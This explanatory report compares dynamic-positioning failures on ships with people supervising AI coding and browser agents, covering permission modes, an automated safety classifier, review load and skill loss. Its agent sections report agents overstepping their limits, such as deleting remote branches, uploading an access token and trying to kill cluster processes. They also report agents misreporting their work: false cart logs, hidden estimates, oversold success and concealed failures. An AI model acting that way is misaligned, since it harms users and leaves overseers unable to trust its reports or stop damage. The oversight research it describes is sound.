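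Hadfield answered that existing guidance already required more. In 2013, the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships, recommended four ways to prevent accidental activation: placing controls where people won't bump them, making them stiffer, requiring a more complex movement to operate them, and covering them or restricting access. Like the IMO, it also called for a clear display, which the rig lacked.

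Leaving some decisions to owners is practical because they know how their crews use the bridge. An owner can glue on a cover without the manufacturer's help, but changing the DP screen requires new software. Hadfield knew of no improvement by 2018 that directly met the requirement for a clear mode display. Making owners responsible for extra protection therefore left the display problem with the party least able to fix it.

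At least one manufacturer, ABB, now rejects the double press. *From incidents to innovation* (Colling, Tolonen and Koponen), which describes ABB's new DP system, calls the reliance on double-push buttons a "design flaw". The new system has lights on the levers, a sound plays when control is transferred, and every screen shows which system is in command. Operators on two of the vessels described earlier put their DP systems into standby by accident, which can't happen on ABB's system because it has no standby mode.

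All three work for ABB, which markets the system as better than its competitors' products. They mention user testing but give no results. Offshore Engineer's *ABB’s Streamlined DP2 System Passes Sea Trials on DEME’s Norse Wind WTIV* (2025) reports that the system passed its trials on a new wind turbine installation vessel. These included proving trials, which check whether a vessel can hold position after equipment faults. Proving trials are not designed to measure whether a distracted operator notices a change of mode.

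The current IMO guidelines date from 2017, and the US Coast Guard's *Regulatory Guidance* lists them alongside the 1994 version. Owners of vessels built between July 1994 and June 2017 may still follow the older design rules. The 2017 guidelines list the mode-change controls as equipment that belongs at the DP control station, whereas on the rig they were two desks away. But IMO does not rule out additional mode buttons elsewhere, and its rule about accidental acts on the "operator's panel" may not cover a button on the bridge wing, though the general rule on single inadvertent acts would still apply.

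### Are accidental mode changes becoming rarer?

In 2018 NOPSEMA wrote that accidental deactivations of DP were "reportedly becoming less frequent". It added that IMCA had recorded two that led to a loss of position in the first half of that year alone, and concluded that more protection was necessary. IMCA has continued to publish similar cases:

| Case | Protection already in place | What happened | Distance moved |
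|---|---|---|---|
| *Button trouble* (2024) | None against a single press | Someone activated a new manual override | About 15 m |
| *Inadvertent act causes loss of DP, once again!* (2025) | Double press | The operator pressed "Take" while trying to silence an alarm | 10 m |
| *Think twice. Press once!* (2026) | An alarm and a mode display that changed at once, but no cover | A crew member on the bridge wing pressed "Em Manual" | 94.5 m |

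The first case is the cable layer described earlier, where an upgrade created a new way to lose DP. IMCA's *Button trouble* (2024) recommends that owners remove such single-action buttons or protect them properly.

In the second case, the operator tried to silence the alarm at one station, then walked to another, where the panel had frozen, a known fault. The "Take" button was next to "Silence". When the operator returned to the DP desk, the vessel was in manual mode. The crew took two minutes to regain control, according to IMCA's *Handling alarms on the bridge* (2025).

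In the third case, a crew member doing maintenance was testing the reset buttons of an alarm that checks whether the officer on watch is still alert, and pressed the emergency manual button by mistake. The master slowed the drift by hand, but DP came back only after the crew member told the operator which button they had pressed and the operator reset it. IMCA attributed the incident to a lack of operational knowledge. The owner retrained the crew and fitted a cover with a warning label.

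A fourth case, *Watch what you are pressing*, followed in October 2026. In IMCA's account, the master of a class 2 vessel leaving a wind farm noticed that the vessel was in backup mode and questioned the bridge team and an electrician.

None of the three buttons in the table appears to have had a cover or a confirmation prompt. These cases therefore suggest that owners have not fitted the newer protections everywhere, but they provide little evidence of how well those protections work. The case that casts the most doubt on the newer protections is the class 3 drilling vessel that changed mode despite a safeguard that required pressing two buttons at once, and investigators never established why.

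No published study appears to compare accidental mode changes before and after owners added covers, prompts or voice alerts. IMCA's totals can't substitute for such a study, because reports of all kinds rose from 147 in 2018 to 260 in 2025. If the share of reports involving accidental mode changes had halved over that period, the number of such reports would have fallen by only about 12%.

The events are also too rare to show quickly whether the changes have worked. Suppose IMCA received three reports of accidental mode changes a year and new protections halved that number. Researchers would need about 15 years of reports before the protections and another 15 after them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

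DP systems could provide better data much sooner. IMO already asks for a record of alarms and status changes. A company could search these logs for every switch out of DP that an operator reversed within a minute or two, and then ask crews which ones were accidental. The results would include near misses that nobody reports, and the company could use the results to compare vessels with and without covers.

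### Deciding in advance when to stop

Other measures limit the harm after something has failed. The most important are the activity-specific operating guidelines (ASOG), which set limits on the vessel's position, the condition of its equipment and the weather. Each limit has a coloured alert level. Yellow usually means the crew should stop work and make it safe, and red means an emergency. The crew can start to withdraw without knowing why a generator failed, and don't have to negotiate with the client while the situation gets worse.

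In a case from IMCA, the bridge crew followed the guidelines, but the technical staff did not. The vessel was working beside an oil platform with a remotely operated underwater vehicle. It had two generators running on each side of its electrical system. When a port generator failed, the other port generator took over its load and the vessel held position. The bridge crew went to yellow alert, recalled the underwater vehicle and began to move the vessel away.

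The guidelines prohibited restarting failed machinery until the vessel was in a safe place, which meant outside the 500-metre zone around the platform. But the technical staff reconnected the generator because they believed they had found the fault. This caused a voltage spike that blacked out the whole port switchboard and left the vessel without redundancy near the platform.

The same bulletin describes a crew who kept restarting a thruster after it shut down. On the third attempt, they lost power on one side. In both cases, people were trying to restore redundancy as quickly as possible, which normally helps. IMCA recommends that technical staff help write the guidelines so that they understand the reasons for them.

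### A second operator and more drills

A second DP operator can notice something the first has missed. But Hadfield says that one operator typically watches the DP system for two hours while the other does different work on the bridge, and then they swap. The rig had two operators on duty, and they still took six minutes to discover which mode the DP system was in.

The second person may also be absent. In the wind turbine collision described earlier, the officer who failed to confirm the return to automatic was alone on the bridge and turned to administrative work, according to IMCA. A second operator can help most by bringing information the first doesn't have, as the crew member from the bridge wing did in 2026.

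IMCA (2026) has also published a guide to DP drills. It covers live drills, tabletop discussions, and "touch drills", which familiarise crews with the controls. The guide focuses particularly on situations where the vessel may hold position only if the operator intervenes.

In a sample drill from IMCA's 2023 bulletin, the crew simulate the failure of a seawater cooling pump in a safe location and watch the standby pump start. They then repeat the test with the standby pump isolated. An observer records how far the vessel moves and how long the crew take to make it safe. Because the participants discuss the expected results beforehand, they practise responding to a known failure but not recognising an unexpected one, which the rig crew struggled to do.

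The quality of drills varies. After the 2025 incident on the class 3 drilling vessel, IMCA warned crews not to treat drills as a monthly "tick box" exercise. Companies could pool the times their observers record to see whether crews respond faster after practice. IMCA's training figures mostly measure participation. IMCA says its online platform has more than 10,000 users, but that number does not measure whether they handle emergencies better.

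### Has the operator been given the wrong job?

All these measures leave the division of work between DP and the operator largely unchanged. Hogenboom, Rokseth and colleagues argue in *Human Reliability and the Impact of Control Function Allocation in the Design* that this division is itself a problem. Designers have automated what the technology could do and left the operator to handle the situations they did not anticipate. Bainbridge made a similar argument, but Hogenboom and colleagues apply it to DP task by task.

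They used a list of what people and machines do best, which Paul Fitts published in 1951. De Winter and Hancock later updated it by surveying about 3,200 people in 103 countries. Applied to the main DP tasks, it gives roughly this result:

| Task | Who does it now | Main abilities needed | Who is better at them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | DP | Speed, power and computation | Machines |
| Detect a loss of position | Both | Detection | Machines |
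| Diagnose the cause | Operator | Mostly judgement | People |
| Decide what to do | Operator | Judgement and improvisation | People |
| Carry out the response | Mostly the operator | Speed and power | Machines |

Hogenboom and colleagues think the division generally suits each side's abilities. The last row is an exception, because the operator has to act when speed matters most.

They see a larger problem in how the tasks affect each other. For example, DP can reject a faulty sensor automatically, but the operator may have to go through several screens to find out that it has. DP also keeps control until it can no longer cope, which leaves the operator little time to use the judgement that people are supposed to be good at.

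Hogenboom and colleagues then used Petro-HRA to estimate the probability that an operator would fail to prevent or recover from a loss of position. Multiplying the method's basic 1% probability of failure by its adjustment factors gave 46,875. Since a probability can't exceed 1, they treated failure as certain and concluded that the operator can't be regarded as a barrier.

That conclusion is too strong. Two of the five operators in the tanker drive-offs described earlier avoided a collision. The calculation also can't show which improvements would help. If the factors for time and displays both fell from 50 to neutral, the result would still be almost 19, so failure would still count as certain. Hogenboom and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is very conservative and covers DP operations in general. They relied on the DP manual, simulator observations and interviews with four experienced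 people.

Their recommendations are more useful than the number. They want displays to show more clearly how DP makes decisions, what its limits are and how risk is changing. They also discuss adaptive automation, which returns control to the operator at set intervals or when signs such as heart rate suggest a need for it. This could keep operators alert and their skills fresh, and they cite studies with positive results. On a DP vessel, however, each return of control could cause the same loss of thrust that led the supply vessel to hit a platform, so adaptive automation would be safe only where the vessel has plenty of room to drift.

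Finally, they recommend that companies avoid DP operations in which a person could not respond in time, or else automate the response.

### Disconnecting automatically

On a drilling rig, automating the response could mean that the system starts the emergency disconnect when the rig's offset or the riser's angle passes a limit, without waiting for a person.

In the earlier example of a drive-off in 500 metres of water, the disconnect has to start within 40 seconds, when the rig is 23 metres off position. If the operator needs 10 seconds to react to the red limit, the crew have to set that limit at about 13 metres, which the rig reaches after 30 seconds. An automatic system that reacts immediately could wait until 23 metres to start the disconnect. The wider limit would give the crew more room to recover from a slow drift without disconnecting.

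An automatic disconnect can also fail when it is needed. If it skipped the driller's step of repositioning the pipe, it might not seal the well unless its rams could cut a joint.

The reliability of an automatic disconnect also depends on what it measures. If it used the same position references as DP, a false jump in those references could make it disconnect a rig that had not moved. If the references drifted together, DP could push the rig away from the well while the displayed position stayed normal, and the disconnect would never start. A sensor that measured the riser's angle would avoid both problems, but it could have its own faults.

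A false disconnect can delay work for days, and Hadfield notes that the well's owner may not allow the rig to continue. Suppose that in 100 rig-years there are two drive-offs that require a disconnect, and that operators would fail to start it in time in 40% of such cases. An automatic system that always disconnected when needed would prevent 0.8 failures. If it disconnected by mistake once every 10 rig-years, there would be 10 false disconnects, or 12.5 for each failure prevented. The system might still be worthwhile if a failure could cause a blowout.

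Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce false disconnects, but only if the sensors did not share a fault. With this requirement, one sensor stuck at a normal reading could also prevent a disconnect that the rig needed. If false disconnects remained common, crews might switch the system off, and the next operator would have to find out whether it was armed.

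## What happens when people take over from AI agents?

A coding agent works in turns. A developer types a request, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, it stops to ask something, or the developer interrupts it. A computer-use agent works in much the same way but operates a web browser, for example to compare prices or fill a shopping cart.

People can take over at several points. They can refuse a step when the agent asks for permission, interrupt the agent partway through a turn, or wait until it stops and tell it what to correct. They can also finish the work by hand or undo it. Refusing a step or sending a correction is only a partial takeover, because the agent then carries on with the task.

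Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that their oversight often began before the agent did anything. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results.

### Permission modes

A permission mode determines which actions an agent can take without asking. Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has four main ones:

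| Mode | What the agent does without asking | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reads files and proposes a plan | Approves or rejects the plan |
| Ask first | Reads files | Approves each command and file change |
| Auto | Edits project files, and takes other actions that an automated check allows | Steps in if the check keeps blocking the agent, or on noticing a problem |
| Bypass | Everything | Steps in on noticing a problem |

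By default, Claude Code used to ask before acting. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether the user has authorised an agent's action. Most actions go through it, but reading files and editing files inside the project do not. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and hands control back to the user. If it is running without a user interface, the process ends instead.

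These handbacks are unlikely to be false alarms. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. If such mistakes were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries. They are not fully independent, because an agent may retry a harmless step in a slightly different form and be blocked again for the same reason. Whether or not the blocks are mistakes, the user has to work out why the agent is stuck after a period when it didn't ask for any input. A DP operator is in much the same position when the system keeps control until it no longer can.

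Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar mode. Its developer reports that about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user at least once.

### What a person finds on taking over

A person who takes over from an agent has to read what it has done. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each request led to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output on average. That output would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Requests from users who seemed expert in their task produced about 3,200 words each, compared with 600 for novices.

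In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent. They ran three tasks at once, so the employees had to leave each one and come back to it. Many found the agent's log long and repetitive, and one said that after missing something, "it's hard for me to go back".

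The log can also be wrong. One participant asked the agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log listed all three items as being in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

Changed files are usually easier to deal with. Programmers keep their code under version control, which records each saved version, so they can compare the agent's edits with the previous version and reverse them. Version control does not reverse actions outside the project. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes, and three of its examples show how much harder those can be to undo:

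- An agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a remote server. A developer can restore a deleted branch if someone still has a copy.
- An agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster. Deleting the file would not help if someone had already copied the token, so the engineer would need to cancel it.
- An agent attempted to change the structure of a production database, which real users depend on. If it stopped halfway, the database could be left in a state that neither the old nor the new software could use.

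Anthropic attributes all three to an agent that was too eager to complete the task. Its brief descriptions don't mention anyone trying to stop the agent, so we can't tell whether an interruption would have worked. But the user would have had little time. If an agent takes ten actions in 45 seconds, the user has less than five seconds to read each command, recognise the danger and interrupt.

A check that runs before the action avoids this problem. In another case at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and to delete resources that other people were using to train models. The classifier blocked the commands before they ran.

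### How often do people step in?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code when the agent still asked for approval by default. Newer users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

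Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which beginners check each step in advance and experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Alternatively, the people who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, since those who disliked the tool had probably stopped using it.

The higher interruption rate also doesn't show that experienced users step in more often overall. A beginner who rejects a permission request also stops the agent, but that doesn't count as an interruption. Users reject about 3% of permission requests. If a turn contained five requests, each with a 3% chance of rejection, the user would reject at least one request in 14% of turns, more than the 9% of turns that experienced users interrupt.

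People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 7% of interruptions came from people who wanted to take the next step themselves.

Interruptions are a small part of how people correct agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Most takeovers in the Claude Code sessions began after the agent had stopped. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of turns they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

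Developers rarely rewrote the agents' code themselves. About 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into the version the developer saved. Developers deleted another 30%, and the agents replaced 8%, which leaves about 3% that developers rewrote. Deleting code and asking for another attempt requires less understanding than repairing it, although the developer still has to notice that something is wrong.

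The two sources differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. They studied a small group of early adopters, while Anthropic sampled its whole user base. The two teams may also have counted different things, since Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes offering a choice of approaches and asking for approval.

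### Do people notice a dangerous command?

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 3% of the commands were dangerous, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, but that may be because people can dislike a plan for many reasons besides safety.

Anthropic tested the users' vigilance more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

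The testers did worse as they approved more requests. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers who were. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product change it wanted to make. Still, the testers would have had to be several times more careless than ordinary users to account for the difference between 13.6% and 89%.

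The published counts also show that testers added little to the classifier. They refused 137 of the 937 commands that it blocked (15%) and only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that people did not make up for the classifier's mistakes.

Real mistakes can be harder for the classifier to catch than planted ones. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code may not want it to overwrite the shared history, and the user is best placed to know. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be worse for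 people who already check every action carefully, and recommends that they review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step.

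### Finding mistakes in finished work

A mistake in finished code may not be visible, unlike a dangerous command that a person is asked to approve. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden mistake in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

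Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden mistakes, or 39%. They were usually confident when they left a mistake in place, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 tasks.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the mistake | 35 |
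| Recognised the mistake | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed the other two in different ways.)

Few participants skipped checking. More often, they checked the wrong thing, for instance by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. The supplied example would not necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance above zero and known something was wrong.

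Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the mistake and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that participants would have found more mistakes by checking more slowly.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the faulty task came straight after one that had failed the check, but 1 of 11 when they completed a task with correct code in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because the second group had only six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

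Among the 36 participants, those who often delegated work to agents were no better at finding hidden mistakes than those who seldom did. This is a reason to doubt that experienced Claude Code users interrupt more because they have become better at spotting trouble, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from experience.

In a small test, a clearer log only slightly improved people's judgments of an agent's answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements, marked each one as met, unmet or unknown, and linked it to the evidence. They tested it on 12 people, who judged whether the agent's answers to questions were correct. Average accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The published figures imply that participants found 13 of 24 wrong answers with either the ordinary log or the new display, so the improvement came entirely from judging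 fewer correct answers to be wrong.

With the new display, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The display repeated the agent's own account of which requirements it had met, so a false statement in the log appeared as a green tick.

### When an agent leaves out what went wrong

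A person can take over sooner if the agent reports that something has blocked its work. In one task in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, that report was easy to miss. Participants asked Magentic-UI how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three then found the correct answer. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

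The estimate may have been in the log, but the final answer looked complete. Many participants concentrated on the final answer and opened the log only if something seemed wrong. An agent can give them a reason to look by putting "I could not find the child's price" beside the total instead of mentioning it only halfway through a long log.

Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the sessions in the collection. At that rate, a developer who ran ten sessions a week would see an exaggerated report about every five or six weeks. This is often enough to matter, but the developer could still get used to believing the reports because exaggerations are rare.

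An agent also can't report a problem it hasn't detected. The agent in the billing task had no failed check to report. To catch hidden mistakes like the one in that task, the person needs an independent test.

### More work than people can review

Agents also give people more work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, sets of proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product.

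The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The company filled much of the gap with automated reviews, which rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

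The effect is easier to see in numbers than in percentages. Suppose the company started with 1,000 pull requests a month:

| What people did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 390 | 650 |
| Approved without a comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| Did not review | 110 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |

People wrote comments on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold.

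He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair. The automated reviews may have caught enough of the mistakes, or many of the old human reviews may not have caught much either. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so hidden mistakes like those in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could accumulate without affecting these measures. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and long-term maintenance costs.

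The company encouraged AI use and put no limit on spending, so its reviewers may have faced an unusually large increase. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a small number of very productive contributors caused it.

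Review rates were lowest for contributors whom the study calls fleet operators. On some measures, people reviewed less than 30% of these contributors' pull requests. But the rate for this group was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any use of AI agents, so agents may have made the problem worse but did not create all of it.

### Do programmers keep the skill to take over?

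Programming skill seems to help people find an agent's mistakes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that checking code requires the ability to write it.

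Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions seems to suggest the opposite. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. The company concluded that knowing the subject of the task matters more than a background in coding.

The two studies measured different things. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if it appeared to achieve the user's goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, code with a hidden mistake passed its check, and most of the participants who missed the mistake were confident in their work. Many of those sessions could have counted as successes under Anthropic's definition. People without programming experience may therefore finish almost as many tasks as software engineers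 but leave more mistakes behind.

Knowing the subject seemed to help when a session ran into trouble. Novices gave up on 19% of such sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Experts turned 15% of them into verified successes, compared with 4% for novices. But an AI model judged each user's expertise from the same transcript that was used to judge the outcome, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went badly could have made its user look less expert.

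These comparisons show that skill is valuable, but they don't show whether using agents erodes it. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about everyday AI use said, "my coding skills are getting rusty". As with DP operators, only testing the same people repeatedly could confirm that their skills had declined.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) comes closer. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for signs of AI use in their practice records, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. A programmer who had simply improved would show the same signs, so Yao also considered evaluations that prohibit AI. The patterns were consistent with these evaluations admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it to replace practice.

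Yao's data are observational, so people who let AI do their practice may have differed in motivation or ability from those who did not. The data also come from people who are still building their skills. An experienced engineer who stops writing code may lose ability more slowly, or lose different parts of it. Two programmers can submit the same AI-assisted solution even if only one could have found a mistake in it, so a manager who sees only finished work can't tell which of them could take over.

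## Which lessons from ships hold for AI agents, and which do not?

A lesson from DP carries over to AI agents only if the condition that caused the problem at sea is also present when a person supervises an agent. The table applies this test to five findings. "Supported" means studies of people working with agents have found the same problem. "Plausible" means the condition exists, but nobody appears to have measured its effect on takeovers. "Weak" means the condition is mostly absent.

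| Finding at sea | Condition behind it | Grade for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Operators miss a change of mode | A light touch changes what the controls do, and the display barely shows it | Plausible |
| Operators lose control during the transfer | The vessel needs constant thrust, and the switch sets it to zero | Weak |
| A failing system looks healthy | The display uses the same faulty data as the automation | Supported |
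| Operators run out of time | The vessel keeps moving while they work out what is wrong | Plausible for irreversible actions |
| Operators may lose skill | They monitor for months and rarely steer by hand | Plausible |

### Missing a change of mode

Claude Code users can change permission mode with a keyboard shortcut, which also changes which of their own settings apply. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules cover any program in Python or a similar language, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules because they would let commands skip its automated check. The rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

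A developer might leave auto mode before a risky job to approve each command personally. If an old rule allows any Python program, the agent can now run one without a prompt or the automated check. The developer may not find the lack of prompts odd, because prompts are rare in auto mode too. A change of mode similarly surprised the operator of the supply vessel with the failed stern thruster.

Anthropic explains how the rules work but doesn't report any accidents of this kind, and no published study appears to count how often users misjudge which mode they are in. When the company made auto mode the default, it notified users in the product, but a user who dismissed the notice could still expect the agent to ask before acting.

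### Stopping an agent

For most coding work, stopping an agent is much less dangerous than leaving DP. A vessel beside a platform can start to drift as soon as its thrusters stop, whereas an agent that stops between two edits leaves the files as they are, and the developer can spend an hour reading them before doing anything.

Stopping an agent doesn't always stop its work. A program it started may keep running, and other agents may continue to edit the same files or rely on a result that the stopped agent never corrected. The agent may leave a database change half finished. The person taking over needs to know what is unfinished, like a dynamic positioning operator who needs to know how much thrust was holding the vessel in place.

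Version control makes many of an agent's mistakes easy to undo, unlike a collision at sea. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency stops and rollbacks might not work for agents that act in novel situations or take irreversible actions. Its argument is based on how agents work and includes no failure rates. The warning applies more to an agent that controls a live system than to one that edits files.

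### Trusting the agent's own account

On one supply vessel, the DP system rejected four accurate references that still appeared to be online, and it estimated the vessel's position from a model that was wrong. An agent's report has a similar weakness, because the AI model that made a mistake usually also writes the account of it. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart when the cart contained two.

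Unlike a DP system, an agent can answer questions about what it did. The rig's crew spent minutes looking for a technical fault, and a correct answer from an agent could save its operator a similar delay. But the answer may be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which AI models gave reasons that had not driven their actions, and research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files.

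Mica Endsley, who ran a study of navigation with Esin Kiris in 1995, returned to Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). One of her five ironies is that the more naturally an AI communicates, the harder it is for people to judge how far to trust it. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, has since presented all five to the industry it regulates in *Five AI paradoxes*.

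Mitchell and colleagues describe a further risk that DP doesn't have. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions to the models' output. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The researchers propose this mechanism but do not test it.

DP vessels guard against shared faults by using position references that work on different principles. A supervisor can likewise check an agent's work against the web page itself, the raw record of commands or a test that the agent did not write. A second summary from the same agent may repeat the first one's error, much as a second satellite receiver may share the first one's fault.

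### A time budget for an agent

The time budget for a drilling rig also works for an agent, with actions in place of metres. For illustration, suppose an agent acts every 4 seconds. Its supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice a fault, 60 to reconstruct what happened and 5 to stop the agent:

time to stop = 20 + 60 + 5 = 85 seconds

further actions = 85 ÷ 4 ≈ 21

The supervisor can reverse all 21 actions if they are edits to files under version control, so the delay does little harm. But if one of them deletes the only copy of a dataset, stopping the agent afterwards won't restore it.

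Now suppose that 1 action in 100 is irreversible. The table compares two ways to reduce the risk. The automated check blocks 89% of irreversible actions, the share of dangerous commands that Claude Code's classifier blocked in Anthropic's experiment.

| What happens after the fault | Further actions | Chance of at least one irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor reconstructs events, then stops the agent | 21 | 19% |
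| Supervisor stops the agent, then reconstructs events | 6 | 6% |
| Supervisor reconstructs events first, with an automated check running | 21 | 2% |
| Supervisor stops the agent first, with an automated check running | 6 | 0.7% |

The calculation treats each action as independent, but irreversible actions may come close together, for instance when an agent publishes its finished work. The check may also do worse on real mistakes. An earlier version missed 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's own sessions, and with that miss rate the 2% in the table would be 3.5%.

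An AI agent should usually stop first, because stopping for a false alarm only interrupts its work, whereas on a vessel it can start a drift.

The deadline is different too. On a rig it depends on the water depth and the acceleration, so the crew can calculate it in advance. An agent's supervisor may have no idea when the next irreversible action will come. But although a rig's crew can't delay the wind, a developer can make the agent wait before taking such an action.

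One person may also supervise many agents, whereas OCIMF recommends two operators for one vessel. If the supervisor in the example watches ten agents in turn for 20 seconds each, an agent that goes wrong will run for about 80 seconds on average before the supervisor looks at it. In that time it will take about 20 more actions, before the 85 seconds begin.

No published study appears to have timed people taking over from a running agent. The nearest figures come from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose participants took about four minutes to identify a wrong answer. If a supervisor needed 230 seconds, the faster average in that study, to notice a fault and work out what had happened, the agent would take almost 60 more actions before being stopped. *AI and the ironies of automation* advises readers to ask how strict the time limits are in their own setting before applying lessons from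 industrial plants. For a coding agent that can't do anything irreversible, there may be no strict limit.

### Practice and skill

Agent users get far more practice at correcting their automation than DP operators do. Users in Baumann and colleagues' collection objected to the agent's work after almost half of its turns, while a DP operator may go years without a loss of position.

Typing a correction, however, does not give users practice at writing code. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a job with agents may never develop the skill to do it themselves. They add that experts can rely on agents too much just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an unfamiliar programming language. If agents become more reliable, users will also have fewer failures to practise on, which is the situation Bainbridge described.

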